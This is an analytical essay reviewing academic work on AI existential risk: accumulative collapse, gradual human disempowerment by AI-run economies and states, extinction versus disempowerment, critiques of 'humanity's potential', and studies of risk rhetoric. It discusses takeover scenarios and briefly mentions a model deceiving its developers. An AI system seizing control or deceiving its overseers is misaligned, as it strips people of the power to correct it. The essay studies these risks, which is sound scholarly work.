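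Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread across the world. But most economies were growing again within a year or so, which makes it poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Connections also let countries help each other, for example by sending vaccines or generators. Her scenario makes a very severe disaster believable, but she gives little support for the separate claim that nobody could ever recover.

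The accumulative hypothesis ends in unrecoverable collapse, so it keeps the two-outcome picture and adds a different route to the bad outcome. The route matters for policy. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, much like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks call for many separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She also allows for a weaker version, in which the accumulated damage is catastrophic but not existential. This version is easier to defend, and it does describe an outcome between survival and destruction.

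### Losing influence one job at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human control with no attack and perhaps no collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. A company needs workers and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep enough people alive, capable and reasonably cooperative. If AI can do that work, the systems can carry on without serving people, even if nobody intends this.

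In the economy, firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and firms that refuse lose business to those that don't. Wages are most people's main source of income, so as wages shrink, human customers have less influence on what the economy produces. Firms also gain by handing decisions about investment and hiring to AI, since human managers are slower and make worse choices.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks but they may still live well, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. In a hypothetical example, if output grows twentyfold while the human share of it falls from 100% to 10%, people have twice as much as before. If their share then falls to 1% with no further growth, they have a fifth of what they started with. They could be even worse off if AI-run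 firms outbid them for land and energy.

Culture changes in a similar way. Until now, every idea has had to spread through human minds, and ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. AI systems can produce stories, arguments and companionship in enormous quantities, and may increasingly exchange them with one another. The ideas that spread could then depend less on what is good for people, and some might spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. The state could become very efficient at administration while depending less and less on its citizens. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms and its security from automated forces has less to fear from a tax strike or a mutiny.

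Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Several tax their people lightly and give them little say. Norway also has great oil wealth, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Income that doesn't depend on citizens therefore seems to make it easier for governments to ignore them, but not inevitable that they will. Even oil states need people to run them, so none is a full test of the argument.

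The three domains interact. Voters could tax AI firms to replace lost wages, but by then those firms might fund political campaigns and write the news. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the process to become irreversible and class the result as an existential risk.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and thinks serious social conflict could come before the most advanced AI does. He is right about the past. Britain's early factory towns, for example, eventually got sewers and labour laws. But resistance has often worked because somebody needed the people resisting, and a strike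 can't threaten a company that has no workers. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest in the early stages, when people still have something to withhold, so the timing of the conflict could decide how it ends.

Gradual disempowerment challenges the two-outcome picture more than accumulative risk does. Lasting relative disempowerment would be a true middle outcome, with people comfortable and perhaps free in private but no longer in charge. Kulveit and colleagues mostly keep the two outcomes, but they treat the irreversible loss of human influence as the catastrophe, so even a peaceful, prosperous world can count as one.

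### Extinct, powerless or flourishing

Cappelen and colleagues would count some of those powerless but comfortable worlds as survival, while Kulveit and colleagues count them as catastrophe. This disagreement is easy to miss when the word "doom" is used. It helps to distinguish extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a future in which people keep the freedom and resources to become as capable as they wish. Under permanent disempowerment, humans live on, possibly in comfort, but AI systems make every important decision and people have no way to regain control.

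Failing to distinguish extinction from disempowerment leads to two common mistakes. Someone may argue that AI wouldn't kill everyone because even a slight concern for humanity would lead it to leave people a planet. That may be a sound reply to a prediction of extinction, but it doesn't answer a prediction of disempowerment, because an AI could spare people and still keep all the power. Conversely, someone who warns of "existential risk" but describes only extinction will not persuade listeners who expect to live under AI rule and don't mind. Many people today have little influence over world events and are content with their lives.

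"Survival or destruction" is an incomplete description because it omits a third outcome, disempowerment. A defender of the two-part division could count disempowerment as a form of either survival or destruction, but choosing between them requires a moral judgment, not a forecast. Even the three-part division has no obvious place for a society in which only a few people control the AI, or for one that loses control and regains it two centuries later.

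### Whose potential?

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's "potential" assumes a particular view of humanity's purpose. They call this view the *techno-utopian approach* and identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanism holds that developing humans into something beyond human has great value. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world has the largest total wellbeing, however many individuals share it. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run.

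The three beliefs fit together partly because of the numbers involved. One low estimate of how many people could live on Earth in the future is 10¹⁶. Bostrom has estimated that computers built across our galaxy's supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated people per century. Anyone who accepts such figures and counts every happy simulation equally will give the present population almost no weight.

Bostrom's 2013 list of existential catastrophes includes failing to reach "technological maturity", which means close to the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that a society living fairly and sustainably for a billion years, without major technical progress, would therefore be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would not consider these the same kind of outcome. Part of the gulf between survival and destruction thus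 comes from the definition, which groups very different futures together.

The philosopher Émile Torres has also asked, since 2021, whose potential this is. In the writings Torres criticises, fulfilling it tends to involve re-engineered bodies, digital minds and the settlement of space. Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out such a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. People who mainly hope that their grandchildren will live decently on a healthy planet might not see it as a loss. A defender of the definition can reply that the word "potential" is deliberately open, and that Toby Ord wants humanity to reflect for a long time before deciding what to do with its future. This answers the charge that the definition requires space settlement, but it doesn't show that people with other hopes have had much influence on how researchers apply it.

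Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach is unrepresentative, citing a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association drew 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men. Cremer and Kemp accept that unpopular beliefs can be true, but they worry that a small group's values may determine which risks everyone else is asked to bear. The criticism has little force against work to prevent extinction, since almost every moral view condemns extinction, but much more against proposals to trade present welfare or political freedom for a better chance of a vast posthuman future.

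Their remedy is to study extinction separately from the question of which societies are good, and to let a wider public deliberate about that question. This would sharpen the line between survival and extinction, because a species either exists or it doesn't. It would also stop anyone from equating extinction with every future in which humanity survives but falls short of a particular philosopher's ideal.

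### Studies of the texts

Two recent studies examine how people write about these futures. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI. The researchers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates, screened the rest, and kept 110 for close reading, then dropped 29 more, leaving 81. At least two of the three researchers read each article and recorded how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

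They found bold claims with little support. Many authors define AI by comparison with people, as a rival that is catching up. Others tie the danger to consciousness. One article predicts that AI will acquire motives when it becomes aware of its own mortality, and another divides history at the point when machines become self-conscious. Few ask who owns the data centres, who would connect an AI to a power grid, or what companies and governments would be doing in the meantime.

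Omitting companies and governments seriously weakens a forecast, because an AI's opportunities depend on what people let it control. The emphasis on consciousness is less damaging than it sounds, because the usual argument for the danger needs only a system that pursues goals effectively, and a chess program can defeat a person without being aware of anything. The sample also excludes most of the debate, which takes place in books, blogs and company reports, and the search was done a year before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared. Bareis and colleagues therefore show that much of the indexed academic literature is badly argued, but not that its conclusion is false. They concede that nobody can prove or disprove these futures and that readers can only judge how plausible they are.

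Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined the assumptions about politics in a much smaller sample. They compared one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023, and the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022. For each text, they asked what a good future looks like, which groups and values matter, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change.

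MIRI puts survival first and wants international controls and an "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen believes "everything good is downstream of growth" and treats regulation as the threat. DAIR wants affected communities to shape technology and to be able to refuse it. Only MIRI's text is mainly about survival or destruction, though Andreessen's also presents a stark choice, between growth and stagnation.

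Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the course of technology as settled in advance, and so narrow the choices that governments consider. Their own evidence only partly supports this. They report that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable, and MIRI's call for governments to halt AI development suggests that it thinks a halt is possible. They also analyse only three texts, each chosen because it is a manifesto, so they can't show what most people in a camp believe or how any government reacted.

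### Present harms and future risks

Critics often complain that the two-outcome picture draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid labour. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, questioned in June 2023 how much attention existential worries deserved. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, had said that his concerns were different from hers and that hers were not "existentially serious". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that such criticism is common in the media but has received much less academic attention.

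Kasirzadeh's hypothesis gives a reason to doubt the opposition between addressing present harms and preventing existential catastrophe. If manipulation, insecurity and distrust can accumulate into a collapse, reducing them also reduces existential risk. Some of the same tools would serve both purposes. Methods that show why a model rejected a loan application, for example, are a first step toward showing why it might deceive its developers. Other measures, such as making lending decisions fairer or banning superintelligence, would mostly help with only one of the two problems.

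Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint about distraction in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a source of immediate harm, or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary readers don't have a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't settle whether lawmakers, journalists and charities, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem when they take up the other.

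### The case for stark language

People who describe the choice as survival or destruction have three good reasons. The simplest is that a society can learn from a recession or a bad law but not from its own extinction, so it makes sense to treat extinction separately even if many other outcomes are possible.

Stark language is also easy to understand and agree on. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement asking leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within months the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted its warning to the European Parliament. She probably would not have quoted a paragraph on relative disempowerment. Attention did not always lead to action, however. Developers did not stop training for the six months that another open letter had requested that year, and in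 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks that the Center had helped draft.

One defence of dividing outcomes into survival and destruction is that middle outcomes may not last. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggested to Cappelen and colleagues that competition with AI could leave people alive but permanently poor. They replied that AI systems competing for resources hard enough to reduce people to subsistence would probably push them below it, causing extinction. If people controlled the AI, or lived with it peacefully, long-term misery would be hard to explain.

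That reply doesn't account for the possibility that "humans control AI" could mean only a few humans do. A dictator with an obedient AI might keep everyone else poor for a very long time. A powerful AI also might not take the last resources people live on if those were a tiny part of what it had. Nature reserves survive because their owners give up little by keeping them, although many reserves shrink. Some middle outcomes look unstable, especially those in which people depend on the goodwill of an AI that is still competing for land and energy. Others could last as long as technology can keep them locked in.

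### Fatalism and haste

Critics also fear that binary talk may lead people to give up if they believe doom is nearly certain, or to race to build superintelligence if they believe everything depends on who builds it first. Cremer and Kemp add that governments could cite enormous stakes to justify dangerous emergency powers.

Jedlička explains how such beliefs could matter whether or not they are accurate. A sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, two governments that each expect the other to seize a decisive advantage through AI could start a conflict before any AI can provide that advantage. But a prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Engineers may close a bridge after a warning, for example, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope their own warning will prompt preventive action.

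The two-outcome view can also make lesser disasters look useful. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They conclude that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use any serious accident to win one, which they call "accident leveraging". They do not favour causing accidents, and they say many would still be worth preventing. The reasoning is valid if the city's destruction would have led to a ban, but nobody can know that in advance, and the deaths would be certain.

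There is less evidence than argument about how audiences respond to such warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured worry about different harms, so they help show whether people were distracted, but not whether they gave up or hurried. Research on other frightening messages, such as health warnings, gives some guidance. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles and found that fear generally made people more likely to act as the message advised, especially when the message also told them they could do something effective. This suggests that "everyone will die" is more likely to discourage people when no remedy, such as a treaty, is proposed with it. The comparison may be too hopeful, because one person can't stop an AI company the way they can stop smoking. Haste is even harder to study with survey experiments, because the people whose haste matters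 most run companies and governments and rarely take part in them.
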